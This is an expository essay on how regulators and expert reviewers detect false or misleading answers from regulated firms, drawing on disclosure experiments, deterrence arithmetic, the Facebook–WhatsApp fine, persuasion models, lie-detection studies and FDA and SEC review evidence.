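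Senders reported good numbers and withheld bad ones, although in theory only those with a 1 should ever have left the report blank. Withholding bad numbers was in their interest because many receivers were not suspicious enough of a blank report. Suppose everyone with a 1 or a 2 leaves the report blank. The correct guess is then 1.5, and if a receiver guesses 2.5, both kinds of sender gain by withholding. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other, and found that senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average.

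*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a later paper, attributes such mistakes to receivers partly ignoring the link between what a sender knows and its decision to speak. When players learned the true number after each round, disclosure moved towards the complete disclosure that theory predicts. Regulators seldom get such feedback. A reviewer who accepts an operator's silence about a test may never find out how the test went. A column on the economics website VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, and officials may need the same help.

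*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) describes a second experiment, in which senders could not stay silent. Each sender received a number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could choose how complicated to make the report. A simple report showed the number itself, while a complex one showed up to 20 numbers that added up to it. As before, the receiver wanted to guess the number accurately, and the sender wanted a high guess. Players swapped roles at random, and in the main sessions both learned the true number after every round.

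Senders chose simple reports, with five numbers or fewer, less than half the time, and most other reports had at least 15. Over time, senders whose true number was 8 or more tended towards simple reports, and those with a 3 or less tended towards very complex ones. Senders with middling numbers chose high complexity in about a third of rounds, even in the second half of the experiment. This benefited them because receivers guessed too high when the true number was low or middling.

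Unlike silence, complexity kept misleading receivers after repeated feedback. To find out why, Jin and colleagues gave players a separate arithmetic test and built their typical errors into a model of how receivers guess. The model reproduced the high guesses for middling numbers only when receivers were either naive about the senders' strategy or overconfident about their own arithmetic. The players' stated beliefs pointed to overconfidence, since they knew that senders used complexity to hide bad news but thought they could add up the numbers well enough anyway. The 2022 journal version of *Complex Disclosure*, however, leaves both explanations open.

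An expert reviewer has a calculator and more time than a laboratory subject, but an application of thousands of pages is far harder to work through than the arithmetic in the experiment. Jin and colleagues mention that General Electric's annual report for 2014 ran to 257 pages, and that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had disclosed some of its creative accounting in filings that few readers could follow. Overconfidence would be a particular danger for specialists because they usually have good reason to trust their own reading.

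Reviewers would be wrong to treat every complicated answer as a bad sign. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, point out that managers use complex disclosures sometimes to obscure and sometimes to inform. They find that complexity does not simply rise as a company's performance gets worse. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2012 model by Eduardo Perez-Richet and Delphine Prady in which even good companies may add complexity to what they submit to a certifier, who has to digest it much as an expert reviewer does. A reviewer can often avoid interpreting complexity by asking for the single figure on which the decision depends.

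### What a penalty has to outweigh

If an operator can't prove its answer and the regulator can't check it at the time, the threat of a later penalty may be the main reason for honesty. An operator that weighs only money will tell the truth if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the false answer

The gain from a false answer is whatever the operator expects it to bring beyond what a true answer would, such as faster approval or less strict conditions. This depends on what the operator believes when it answers, even if the regulator would have made the same decision either way.

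Suppose a manufacturer with an annual turnover of €5 billion has a failed test to report. It expects that disclosing the failure would delay its approval by six months and cost it €40 million in profit. The law allows a fine of up to 1% of turnover, or €50 million, which is more than the profit it would keep by hiding the failure. But if the manufacturer thinks the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out, the expected fine is only €10 million. Hiding the failure would leave it €30 million better off on average.

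The regulator would need an 80% chance of detection to deter the manufacturer with that fine. If detection stayed at 20%, the fine would have to exceed €200 million, or 4% of turnover. The regulator could also add consequences other than fines. If it would also withdraw the approval, costing the manufacturer a further €300 million, the expected loss would rise to €70 million and the manufacturer would do better to answer truthfully.

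The condition assumes that a company calculates as a single person would, but an engineer or a lawyer writes the answer, under a manager who may have a launch date to meet and may have left before any fine is imposed. Criminal liability, like that imposed after the false statements about Davis-Besse, can punish individuals whom a fine on the company's turnover would not affect. Many people also tell regulators the truth without making the calculation. The condition is most useful for identifying situations in which a regulator is relying on the good character of the people who answer.

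### Facebook's answer about WhatsApp

The European Commission's case against Facebook illustrates these quantities. When the Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it considered whether joining the two networks would strengthen Facebook through network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. The answer depended partly on whether Facebook could link the accounts of people who used both services.

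Facebook replied that linking Facebook and WhatsApp accounts would be technically difficult, because Facebook identified people by a Facebook ID and WhatsApp by a mobile phone number. According to *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the Commission accepted this despite third parties' claims to the contrary.

The European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2017) dates the information request to 18 September 2014 and Facebook's reply to 23 September. The Commission cleared the merger ten days later. According to Bird & Bird, the Commission has since explained that merger deadlines leave it no time for a thorough investigation of its own, so it must be able to rely on what the companies write.

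The Commission knew of the contradiction before WhatsApp's announcement made it public. According to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, Facebook itself had sent the Commission a paper on 30 June 2016 about planned improvements to its products. The paper mentioned a form of matching between the two services that was "not widely available in 2014". This wording left open the possibility that the matching had been available to some extent, which was hard to reconcile with the earlier answer.

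On 28 July the Commission sent a formal demand for information, saying it suspected a misleading answer. Facebook replied within a week and supplied internal documents on 8 and 12 August. Two more requests followed. The Commission does not say in that report what the documents contained, but they are a likely source for its later finding about what Facebook staff had known in 2014. Bird & Bird suggest that the Commission reopened the matter because of public sources, but judging by the dates, Facebook's own paper is the more likely reason.

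In December 2016 the Commission formally accused Facebook of misleading it "intentionally or at least negligently". Facebook admitted negligence in March 2017, and gave up its rights to a hearing and to see the Commission's file. On 18 May the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for two infringements, one in the original notification and one in the reply to the information request. Facebook said its errors were not intentional, according to Fortune's *EU Fines Facebook $122 Million For ‘Misleading Information’ in Its WhatsApp Deal* (2017).

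The Commission found out in this case because Facebook wanted to use the feature it had said it could not build. Millions of users would eventually have seen the result. A false answer about an internal test, or about a risk that never materializes, may leave no such public evidence. So the case shows that a regulator can later discover a false answer that it missed during the review, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

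### Why maximum fines overstate deterrence

According to Fortune, the Commission could have fined Facebook up to 1% of its turnover, or $276 million based on its 2016 results. It fined Facebook the equivalent of $122 million, about 44% of the maximum. Under the older merger rules, the ceiling applied to each infringement. If it still did in 2017, the maximum for two infringements would have been twice as high, and Facebook paid about 22% of it.

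EU law requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement, and the Commission also takes account of mitigating circumstances. It called Facebook's infringements serious but reduced the fine because Facebook had cooperated. Regulators have a sensible reason to offer such a discount, since an admission saves them a long investigation, but a company deciding how to answer a question can count on the discount in advance.

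Enforcement had also been rare. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) notes that the maximum fine was €50,000 until 2004, when the EU raised it to 1% of worldwide turnover. The Commission did not use the higher ceiling until the Facebook decision in 2017, so no company had been fined under it when Facebook wrote its answer in 2014. Before 2004, the Commission had fined companies in five cases, and the largest total was €100,000, for two infringements, according to Bird & Bird. The absence of fines after 2004 may mean that companies were telling the truth, but a company tempted to mislead had little reason to fear a fine based on past enforcement.

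Delay weakens the deterrent further. Facebook paid about 32 months after its misleading reply. If the manufacturer in the example above received a similar discount, its maximum fine of €50 million would fall to about €22 million. With a similar delay and an interest rate of 10% a year, that fine is worth about €17 million on the day the manufacturer answers. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is then about €3.4 million, less than a tenth of the €40 million it gains. The 20% is an assumption, and nobody can observe the true rate because undetected false answers are not counted.

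Facebook's fine was small compared with what was at stake, at about 0.6% of the more than $19 billion it paid for WhatsApp. Even if Facebook had been certain of the fine, it could have had more to lose from the risk that a truthful answer would delay the merger or lead to conditions on it. This does not show that anyone at Facebook made such a calculation. The false answer turned out to gain the company little, since the European Commission would have cleared the merger anyway. But Facebook could not have been sure of that when it replied, and the Commission found that it had known the question mattered to the assessment.

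A regulator's other threats may deter more than fines. The Commission can revoke a merger clearance that rests on incorrect information for which one of the companies is responsible, and Bird & Bird report that it has done so before. In the manufacturer's case, the threat of losing the approval would deter a false answer even with the smaller fine, the delay and the 20% chance of detection. The threat is weaker when the decision did not depend on the false answer, as with Facebook. The EU AI Act also states its fines as maximums, but developers of the AI models it covers have no such clearance to lose.

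Penalties also affect what an operator does when it discovers that an earlier answer was wrong. Suppose the manufacturer made an honest but careless mistake. If it says nothing, it faces a 20% chance of a €22 million fine, or €4.4 million on average. It will come forward only if it expects that to cost less. After the Facebook decision, Bird & Bird asked whether companies should contact the Commission on their own initiative when they realize that they may have misled it. A regulator that wants such corrections has to offer a steep discount on the fine, but a company could then mislead it on purpose, get the approval, and confess afterwards for a reduced fine. The regulator can limit this by reserving the discount for corrections that arrive before it decides, while the true answer can still change the result.

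## How questions can expose a false answer

A fine deters a false answer only if the operator expects the regulator to detect it, and a reviewer can make detection more likely by asking better questions.

### Questions that an operator can fail

Suppose a manufacturer makes relief valves, which open to stop a boiler from bursting. "Are your tests adequate?" is a poor question to send it, because almost no fact could make the answer "yes" false. The manufacturer could say yes after a thousand tests or after two, and mean it. A reviewer could ask these questions instead:

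1. How many valves of this model did you test between January and June, and at what pressure did each one open?
2. For each valve that opened at the wrong pressure, what did you change, and which later valves include the change?
3. Can you send us the test rig's log for 14 March, and the certificate showing when you last calibrated its gauge?

The question about numbers commits the manufacturer to details that someone can check. If it replies that it tested 40 valves and all of them opened between 9.8 and 10.2 bar, a former employee or a later inspection could prove it wrong. The manufacturer also can't claim afterwards that it understood "adequate" differently.

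Asking what changed makes a false account harder to keep consistent. A manufacturer that hides a failed test also has to hide the repair, which would normally show up in drawings, parts orders and delivery dates. An honest engineer can look these up, but someone inventing the answer has to work out what each record would show and stick to that version in the next round of questions.

The regulator is asking for a log that must have been made if the manufacturer ran the test. What a missing log means depends on how the readings are recorded. If the rig saves a log automatically, the manufacturer needs to explain why it is missing. If engineers write the readings on loose paper, an honest manufacturer may have lost them.

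Before sending a question, a reviewer can try writing down an answer that would count against the operator. If no such answer exists, the reviewer is probably only asking for reassurance.

An operator can answer a precise question exactly as worded and still leave out something relevant. For example, a manufacturer that calls its failed attempts "trial runs" might leave them out of its count of tests and consider the answer true. The reviewer can avoid this by asking for every run in which the manufacturer put a valve under pressure, whatever it called the run. The reviewer can also finish with a broad question about anything else that affects whether the valve opens in time. The answer will seldom expose anything by itself, but it makes an omission harder to excuse later.

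### When more detail helps

Suppose a false answer contains 20 invented details, and the reviewer has a 10% chance of checking each one and finding it false. If these chances are independent, the probability that the reviewer catches at least one false detail is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

The result depends heavily on whether the details are independent. If all 20 come from one test log, and the reviewer has only a 10% chance of obtaining it, the chance of detection stays at 10%. The table shows intermediate cases, assuming the reviewer has a 10% chance of obtaining each record and any record obtained would expose the details based on it.

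| Separate records behind the 20 details | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Asking for one figure that depends on a different record, such as a supplier's delivery note, would improve the odds of exposing a false answer, but asking for ten more figures from the same log would not.

The calculation also assumes that the operator invented every detail, whereas a careful liar changes as few as possible. If 18 of the details are true and two are false, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, even when every detail has its own record. This is a good reason to ask about the consequences of a claim, since an operator who lied then has to falsify more details to protect the original lie.

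Honest answers contain mistakes too. Suppose each true detail has a 1% chance of looking false because of a typing error or an outdated record. An honest operator that supplies 20 details has an 18% chance of at least one apparent contradiction. If 50 of 1,000 operators invented all their details, the reviewer would find contradictions in about 44 of the false answers and 173 of the 950 honest ones. About four out of five operators with a contradiction would be honest, so the reviewer should ask about it before suspecting a lie.

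### Which claim to check

Reviewers can't check everything. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can verify only one of the facts that a speaker claims. The speaker wants approval whatever the truth is, and faces no penalty for lying. The listener wants to approve only those who deserve it, and chooses a rule in advance.

The paper's main example is easy to adapt to a regulator. Suppose a plant has two safety systems, each with a quality score between 0 and 1, and every combination of scores is equally likely. The regulator should approve the plant if the two scores add up to at least 1. The operator knows both scores, but the regulator has time to measure only one system.

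If the regulator ignores what the operator says, the best it can do is measure one system and approve the plant if the score is at least 1/2, which will be wrong a quarter of the time. It could instead ask for both scores, measure one system at random and approve the plant if the measurement matches the claim. Deserving operators would tell the truth and pass. Undeserving operators would report one score truthfully, exaggerate the other, and pass half the time. Since half of all operators are undeserving, the regulator would again be wrong a quarter of the time.

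A better rule lets the operator choose which system the regulator measures, and sets a threshold z that it must reach. This rule makes two kinds of mistake:

- It approves undeserving plants with one strong system and one very weak one. For z of at least 1/2, these make up (1 − z)² of all plants.
- It refuses deserving plants with two middling systems. These make up (2z − 1)²/2.

The total is smallest at z = 2/3, where it is 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. The threshold has to be higher than 1/2 because an operator that has a passing system will show it.

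No other rule can do better, however the regulator words its questions. Glazer and Rubinstein prove this by comparing three operators. Anna's plant deserves approval. Ben's has the same first score as Anna's but too low a second score, while Carla's has the same second score but too low a first. If the regulator refuses Anna when she makes her case, it makes a mistake. If it approves her based on the first system, Ben can make the same case and pass. If it approves her based on the second, Carla can. The chances of a mistake about the three operators therefore add up to at least 1, and applying this to the whole range of plants gives the minimum of 1/6.

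Random checks work better in some other cases. Suppose a product has to pass at least two of three tests, and all eight combinations of passes and failures are equally likely. If the regulator chooses which test to check in a predictable way, it will be wrong about at least two of the eight combinations, or 25%. It does better to ask the operator to name two tests that the product passed, and then check one of them at random. Only products with exactly one pass can then be wrongly approved, and this happens half the time, so the regulator is wrong in 3/16 of cases, or about 19%.

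Random checks are probably more valuable than the model implies, because the speaker in the model has nothing to lose by lying. A random check that contradicts a claim gives a real regulator grounds for a fine. The rule with the 2/3 threshold produces no such evidence, because the operator only has to show its good system and can do so without saying anything false.

A reviewer who lets an operator choose its evidence should also remember that the operator may have stronger evidence than it presents. *Selected Facts*, a later paper that builds on this model, finds that a speaker will not always present the strongest fact in its favour.

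### What interview experiments found

Psychologists have tested how well people recognise lies, mostly in speech. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. It excludes studies that trained the judges or gave them special aids. In a typical study, about 40 people judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute each.

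The people judging the statements were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies. Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006) note in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* that police officers, judges and customs officers also score only just above chance.

A reviewer with this level of skill should give little weight to an impression that an answer is dishonest. If 100 of 1,000 answers were false, the reviewer would suspect 47 of them, along with about 350 of the 900 true ones. Only 12% of the suspected answers would be false, compared with 10% of all answers.

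Interviewers are much better at telling whether a suspect is lying when they already hold evidence and use it well. In an experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, 82 police trainees each questioned one mock suspect, who either lied or told the truth. Some of the trainees had learned to let the suspect give a free account first, then ask questions that gave the suspect a chance to mention the facts covered by the evidence, and only then reveal the evidence. The trained interviewers judged 85.4% of suspects correctly and the untrained ones 56.1%. With so few interviews, the benefit of the training could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to nearly 50 percentage points, assuming 41 trainees in each group.

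The training worked because liars who don't know what evidence the interviewer has tend to deny or avoid facts that the evidence supports. *Police officers use of evidence to elicit admissions in a fictitious criminal case*, a later study, explains that a guilty suspect who hears the evidence at the start can build a story around it, while an innocent one usually volunteers the relevant information anyway.

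A reviewer could ask written questions in the same order. Suppose the regulator has an invoice showing that the valve manufacturer bought 12 replacement springs in March. If the reviewer begins with the invoice, the manufacturer can say it bought the springs for stock. The reviewer could instead begin by asking how many valves the manufacturer repaired in March and what spare parts it keeps. If the manufacturer replies that it repaired none and stocks no springs, the invoice is much harder to explain.

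Interviewers can also ask about things a liar has not prepared for. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Aldert Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed pairs of people about a lunch they said they had eaten together. Some pairs had eaten together, while others had only agreed on the story. The interviewer began with questions liars could expect, then asked about the layout of the restaurant and the order of events, and had each person draw the room. The liars' answers matched less well than the truthful pairs' did, but only on the unexpected questions. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of people from these answers, and the drawings worked best.

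*Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information Rather Than Passive Behavioral Observation* (Timothy Levine and colleagues, 2014) reports the highest accuracy. People played a trivia game for money and had an opportunity to cheat, and experts then questioned them freely. One expert was right in all 33 of his interviews. In a second experiment, five others were right about cheating in 97.8% of 89 interviews. Students who watched recordings from the two experiments were right about 79% and 94% of the time, far above the usual 54%, so much of the success must have come from the questions and the responses to them. But the experiments tested only six experts on one kind of cheating, in a situation they understood well. The experts could also press for a confession, which a regulator is unlikely to get by letter.

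### Why written replies are different

Mock suspects answer alone, from memory and within seconds, whereas an operator that receives a written question may have 30 days to reply, with a legal department and its own earlier replies to consult. These advantages weaken unexpected questions more than any other method, because two engineers who would have drawn a room differently can agree on one drawing before the company sends it. In nuclear licensing, the applicant also sees a draft of the question before receiving the final version.

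Preparation helped liars in the experiments too, though only slightly. Bond and DePaulo found 15 studies that varied whether speakers had time to prepare. Judges were about a seventh of a standard deviation less accurate about planned messages, which also sounded a little more truthful. The speakers were individuals making short statements, so several weeks' work by a team could have a much larger effect.

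The people who write a company's false reply may believe it. A lawyer may be passing on what a manager said, and the manager may never have heard about the failed test. The experiments depend on the respondent knowing the truth. To reach someone who does, a reviewer can ask the company to name the engineer responsible for each part of the answer, or question the engineers directly during an audit.

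A written reply gives the reviewer exact wording to compare with other documents, and weeks to do it. When several departments contribute to a false reply, more people know about it and may leave emails or drafts behind. The reviewer also doesn't lose much by not seeing the speaker's face. According to Bond and DePaulo, judges in the experiments did about as well with transcripts as with recordings, and better than with silent video.

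Holding back evidence should also work in writing, because it depends on what the operator knows about the reviewer's file rather than on nerves or memory. However, it may conflict with the regulator's procedure. The NRC's questions, for example, start by stating the problem. This clears up confusion quickly, but it also helps a dishonest applicant tailor an answer, just as a police officer helps a dishonest suspect by opening the interview with the evidence.

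Laboratory accuracy rates are therefore a poor predictor of how many false replies a regulator would catch. The experiments give better support for the order of questioning, in which the regulator first gets the operator's account, then rules out the easy explanations, and only then reveals the information it already has.

### When questions teach the operator what to write

Detailed questions can also help a dishonest operator by showing it what the regulator wants to hear. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) opens with a man who wanted to get into a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told him he could enter only if he was meeting a friend inside. He said he was, and later admitted that without her explanation he wouldn't have known which lie to tell.

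An online experiment tested the idea with people who had taken a course in game theory. Participants first said whether they usually went to bed before or after midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then imagined that they wanted to enter a lottery that would admit them only if their three answers obeyed six rules. The organisers could not check the answers, and only two of the eight possible combinations obeyed all the rules.

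Some people could tell from the rules how to lie. One rule required anyone who went to bed before midnight and was born on an even day to prefer cheesecake. Someone who met both conditions but preferred chocolate cake could see that changing the cake answer would satisfy the rule, and that one change was enough to pass. Other people's true answers also broke a rule, but changing an answer to satisfy it broke another.

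In the main experiment, 80% of participants whose true answers obeyed the rules gave passing answers. Among those whose true answers broke the rules, 54% passed when the rules led straight to a successful lie, and 36% passed when they did not. Participants in this last group who passed typically took more than five minutes, about twice as long as those with more helpful rules.

Glazer and Rubinstein ran two more versions with different rules but the same two passing combinations. The following results combine everyone whose true answers should have failed.

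| Failing combinations that the rules led straight to a pass | People with failing true answers | Share who passed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 188 | 57% |
| 3 of 6 | 441 | 43% |
| None | 100 | 34% |

The standard was the same each time, so the wording of the rules probably explains much of the difference. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large for that.

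Confusing rules would do little to protect a regulator against a company. In the model, the person answering has limited time and "does not have access to expert advice", but a company's lawyer could try all eight combinations on paper in a few minutes. Helpful rules would help the lawyer at least as much as they helped the participants.

A regulator might instead conceal what it is looking for. In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) imagine someone who wants to find scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If the questionnaire asks about each field directly, a cheat who studies the accepted answers will notice that anyone who says no to one field says yes to the other two, and can always pass by following that pattern. The questionnaire could instead ask whether the scholar knows each of three books, each combining two of the fields. A scholar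 with two of the interests knows one book, and a scholar with all three knows them all. The answer about one book then doesn't reveal the answer about another, so a cheat who looks only for links between pairs of answers has to guess, and succeeds half the time.

When there are many acceptable types of respondent, a complex enough questionnaire can reduce such a cheat's chance of passing almost to zero. But the protection disappears if the cheat can spot more complicated patterns. In the example of the books, a cheat who considers all three answers together will always pass.

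Adding questions doesn't necessarily help either. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with four acceptable types of respondent and three questions. The cheat can narrow the possibilities to four sets of answers, three of them acceptable, and so has a 3/4 chance of success. A further question that separates two of the acceptable types creates a fourth acceptable set of answers. There is still only one wrong set, so the cheat's chance rises to 4/5.

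In these models the cheat cannot copy an accepted answer. In practice, regulators such as the NRC and the SEC publish much of their correspondence, so an operator can often read how others satisfied the same reviewer and borrow their wording. Disguised questions would also be hard to defend in licensing, because an applicant is entitled to know which rule it has to meet.

A regulator can disclose its standard and still keep its checks unpredictable. For example, it could tell every valve manufacturer that the valves must open within 2% of the set pressure and that it may ask for any test log from the past year, without saying which logs it will request or what it already has from suppliers. Revealing the standard does most harm when words alone can satisfy it. A manufacturer that learns reviewers like the phrase "comprehensive test programme" can add it to its next reply, but one that learns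 they will ask for raw logs from dates they choose has to run the tests or forge a year's worth of logs.

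## What expert reviewers find and what they miss

A regulator that asks for the right logs still needs someone who can interpret them. The interview experiments suggest that a general sense of who is lying gives people almost no help, so a reviewer's value must come mostly from knowing the subject.

### What expertise adds

Expert reviewers can spot omissions because they know what a file should contain. In the NRC's model question, the reviewer could name eleven isotopes missing from the owner's list, which a lay reader would have had no reason to think was incomplete.

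Experts can also tell whether a result is plausible. Suppose a manufacturer bends 20 metal brackets back and forth until they break, and reports that all 20 broke within 1% of the same number of bends. An engineer knows that the lives of seemingly identical metal parts often differ severalfold in such tests, and would ask whether the manufacturer tested all 20 brackets or tested one and copied the result. A lawyer might take the same report as a sign of excellent quality control. This judgement depends on experience, so it works badly for new technology. A regulated party that knows the field as well as the reviewer could also invent figures with the right amount of scatter.

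Experts can reanalyse an operator's results instead of accepting its interpretation. In 2004 Bayer's laboratory reported on a test of the pesticide ethoprophos in pregnant rats and their young. Reviewers working for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined the study in January 2005 and found that male pups were unusually active at every dose. Bayer's report had apparently not drawn that conclusion. In April 2005 an EU evaluation of the same study mentioned no behavioural effects in the young at any dose, and the EU approved the substance from 2007, according to Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*.

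An expert also has a better idea of what to ask next. Matthew Kubic, an accounting researcher, found that SEC reviewers were more likely to catch an error when they asked additional accounting questions or wrote again after an inadequate reply (*How Effective Is the SEC in Identifying Financial Reporting Errors?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). The extra questions may not fully explain this, since reviewers probably press harder when they already suspect a problem.

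### Summaries and raw data

When a drug company applies for approval in the United States, it gives the FDA data on individual patients as well as its own analysis. FDA statisticians can rerun the main analysis, change how it accounts for patients who dropped out, or leave out one hospital to see whether the benefit depends on that hospital's data. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally worked from the companies' analyses and didn't begin a pilot with raw data until 2022.

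Suppose a company tests a drug against a placebo, with these results:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who started | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who dropped out | 30 | 10 |
| Patients who improved | 42 | 45 |
| Improved, as a share of those who finished | 60% | 50% |
| Improved, as a share of those who started | 42% | 45% |

The company could truthfully report that 60% of the patients who finished the trial on the drug improved, compared with 50% on the placebo. But among everyone who started, the drug did slightly worse than the placebo, and that is the fairer comparison if side effects made patients stop taking the drug. A reviewer who has only the two percentages would have to think to ask about dropouts, while one with a record for each patient can count them.

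Published accounts of antidepressant trials can differ greatly from a regulator's records. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and the companies published 37 of them. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 were published as if they had succeeded, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs also appeared 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's reviews.

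A negative trial can appear positive in print if its authors change the measure of success. Companies register their trials with the FDA in advance and name a primary outcome, which determines whether the trial succeeds. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74, and counted ten in which the published article left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one, changes that nobody could have detected from the articles alone.

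Journals also use expert reviewers, so the gap between journals and the FDA probably has more to do with what each group of reviewers could see than with how skilled they were. FDA reviewers had a list of the trials, the registered plans and the patient data. The comparison doesn't measure these advantages separately, but reviewers could find the 22 missing trials from the list and the switched outcomes from the plans. Access to patient data may therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

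Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that, for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, journals reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones in line with the FDA's conclusions. Published trials exaggerated these drugs' effect half as much as they had for the older ones. Between the two groups of approvals, new rules required companies to register trials publicly and report results, so the improvement may owe more to better disclosure than to better reviewing. The sample is small and covers one class of drugs.

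Even the FDA's files can be incomplete when outsiders request them. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that the agency's reviews of six antidepressants, released on request, omitted the average improvement in nine trials that had found no significant benefit. The companies had been required to submit these results, but the FDA had not released them.

A dispute over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone shows more clearly what raw data can add. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical reviewer, went back to patients' case files from RECORD, a trial that GlaxoSmithKline had run to test whether the drug harmed the heart. He concluded that the trial had missed or mishandled heart problems, mostly in ways that favoured the drug. A summary table would not have revealed the mistakes he alleged, because they lay in how the trial's staff had classified events before anyone counted them.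 But the raw data also let a team at Duke University check Marciniak's conclusions. The team reassessed the deaths, heart attacks and strokes and got results close to the original ones, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug.

### Errors planted on purpose

Experimenters can measure how much reviewers miss by planting errors in a document. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The reviewers commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and none found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or requiring reviewers to sign their reports, made no significant difference.

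*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, each received the same three papers over several months, with nine major and five minor errors inserted in each paper.

| Paper | Major errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, 1998 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| *BMJ* trial, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
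| *BMJ* trial, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| *BMJ* trial, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that can favour one group. They were worse at noticing errors about the study's context. In a separate experiment with a made-up manuscript, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

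In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. So although some reviewers probably stopped looking once they had found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper, that can't be the main reason they missed errors.

Training helped reviewers a little, but only briefly. The two trained groups in the *BMJ* trial, which took either a workshop or a self-taught course, found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* that there was no longer any evidence of a benefit six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, so some of the gain may have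 come from their being harsher. In *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, Cochrane concluded that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews, but it had little confidence in most of the evidence.

A tool that structures the reviewer's work may help more than a short course. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that, in a study of 120 published drug and treatment trials, early-career researchers trained to use an online checklist detected inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual processes. In the trials that Cochrane reviewed, emailing reviewers to remind them of a checklist probably had little or no effect. A checklist mainly helps reviewers notice that an expected item is missing, and is less useful when the item is present but wrong.

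The experiments show that qualified people can read a document carefully and still miss most of its errors, but a regulator should not assume that its own staff would also miss two-thirds of them. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid, spend a few hours on a paper, rarely see raw data and cannot compel an answer. Regulators employ specialists who may have months, detailed review plans and the power to refuse approval. But the experimenters chose errors that a reader could find in a short paper, while an operator may bury a problem in thousands of pages or leave it out. The planted errors also imitated poor methods rather than deliberate deception.

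### What SEC reviewers catch

The SEC's published letters allow a more direct measurement. A company that discovers a significant error in its past accounts has to issue a correction, called a restatement. Researchers can then look at periods the SEC reviewed and check whether its staff asked about the item that was later corrected.

*Examining the Examiners* (Kubic, 2021) found that in reviews where the SEC sent a comment letter, its staff detected an error that led to a restatement 4.6% of the time, while companies eventually restated 13.6% of the periods under review. That implies a detection rate of about 34%. An earlier draft of the paper, based on 17,624 letters from 2005 to 2014, put the rate at 47.6%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how a researcher decides that a question led to a correction. *SEC Disclosure Regulation of State Sponsors of Terrorism and Financial Reporting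 Oversight* (Hills, Kubic and Mayew, 2020) counts an error as caught only if the company corrected it during the review or within 135 days, and the correction was on the same topic as one of the SEC's questions.

The true detection rate is probably lower than either figure, because the data omit errors that nobody found. The figures also exclude reviews that ended without a letter. In the draft, the SEC's reviewers were better at catching severe and pervasive errors and those connected with fraud, and worse at catching errors in income taxes, which affect almost every transaction a company makes.

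The kind of expert on a review team matters more than the team's size. Larger teams caught more errors, but Kubic traced this to the number of accountants on them. Hills and colleagues found that teams with more lawyers were less likely to detect an accounting error. In *Styles of Regulators*, Do and Zhang also link professional accounting qualifications among SEC staff to fewer later restatements.

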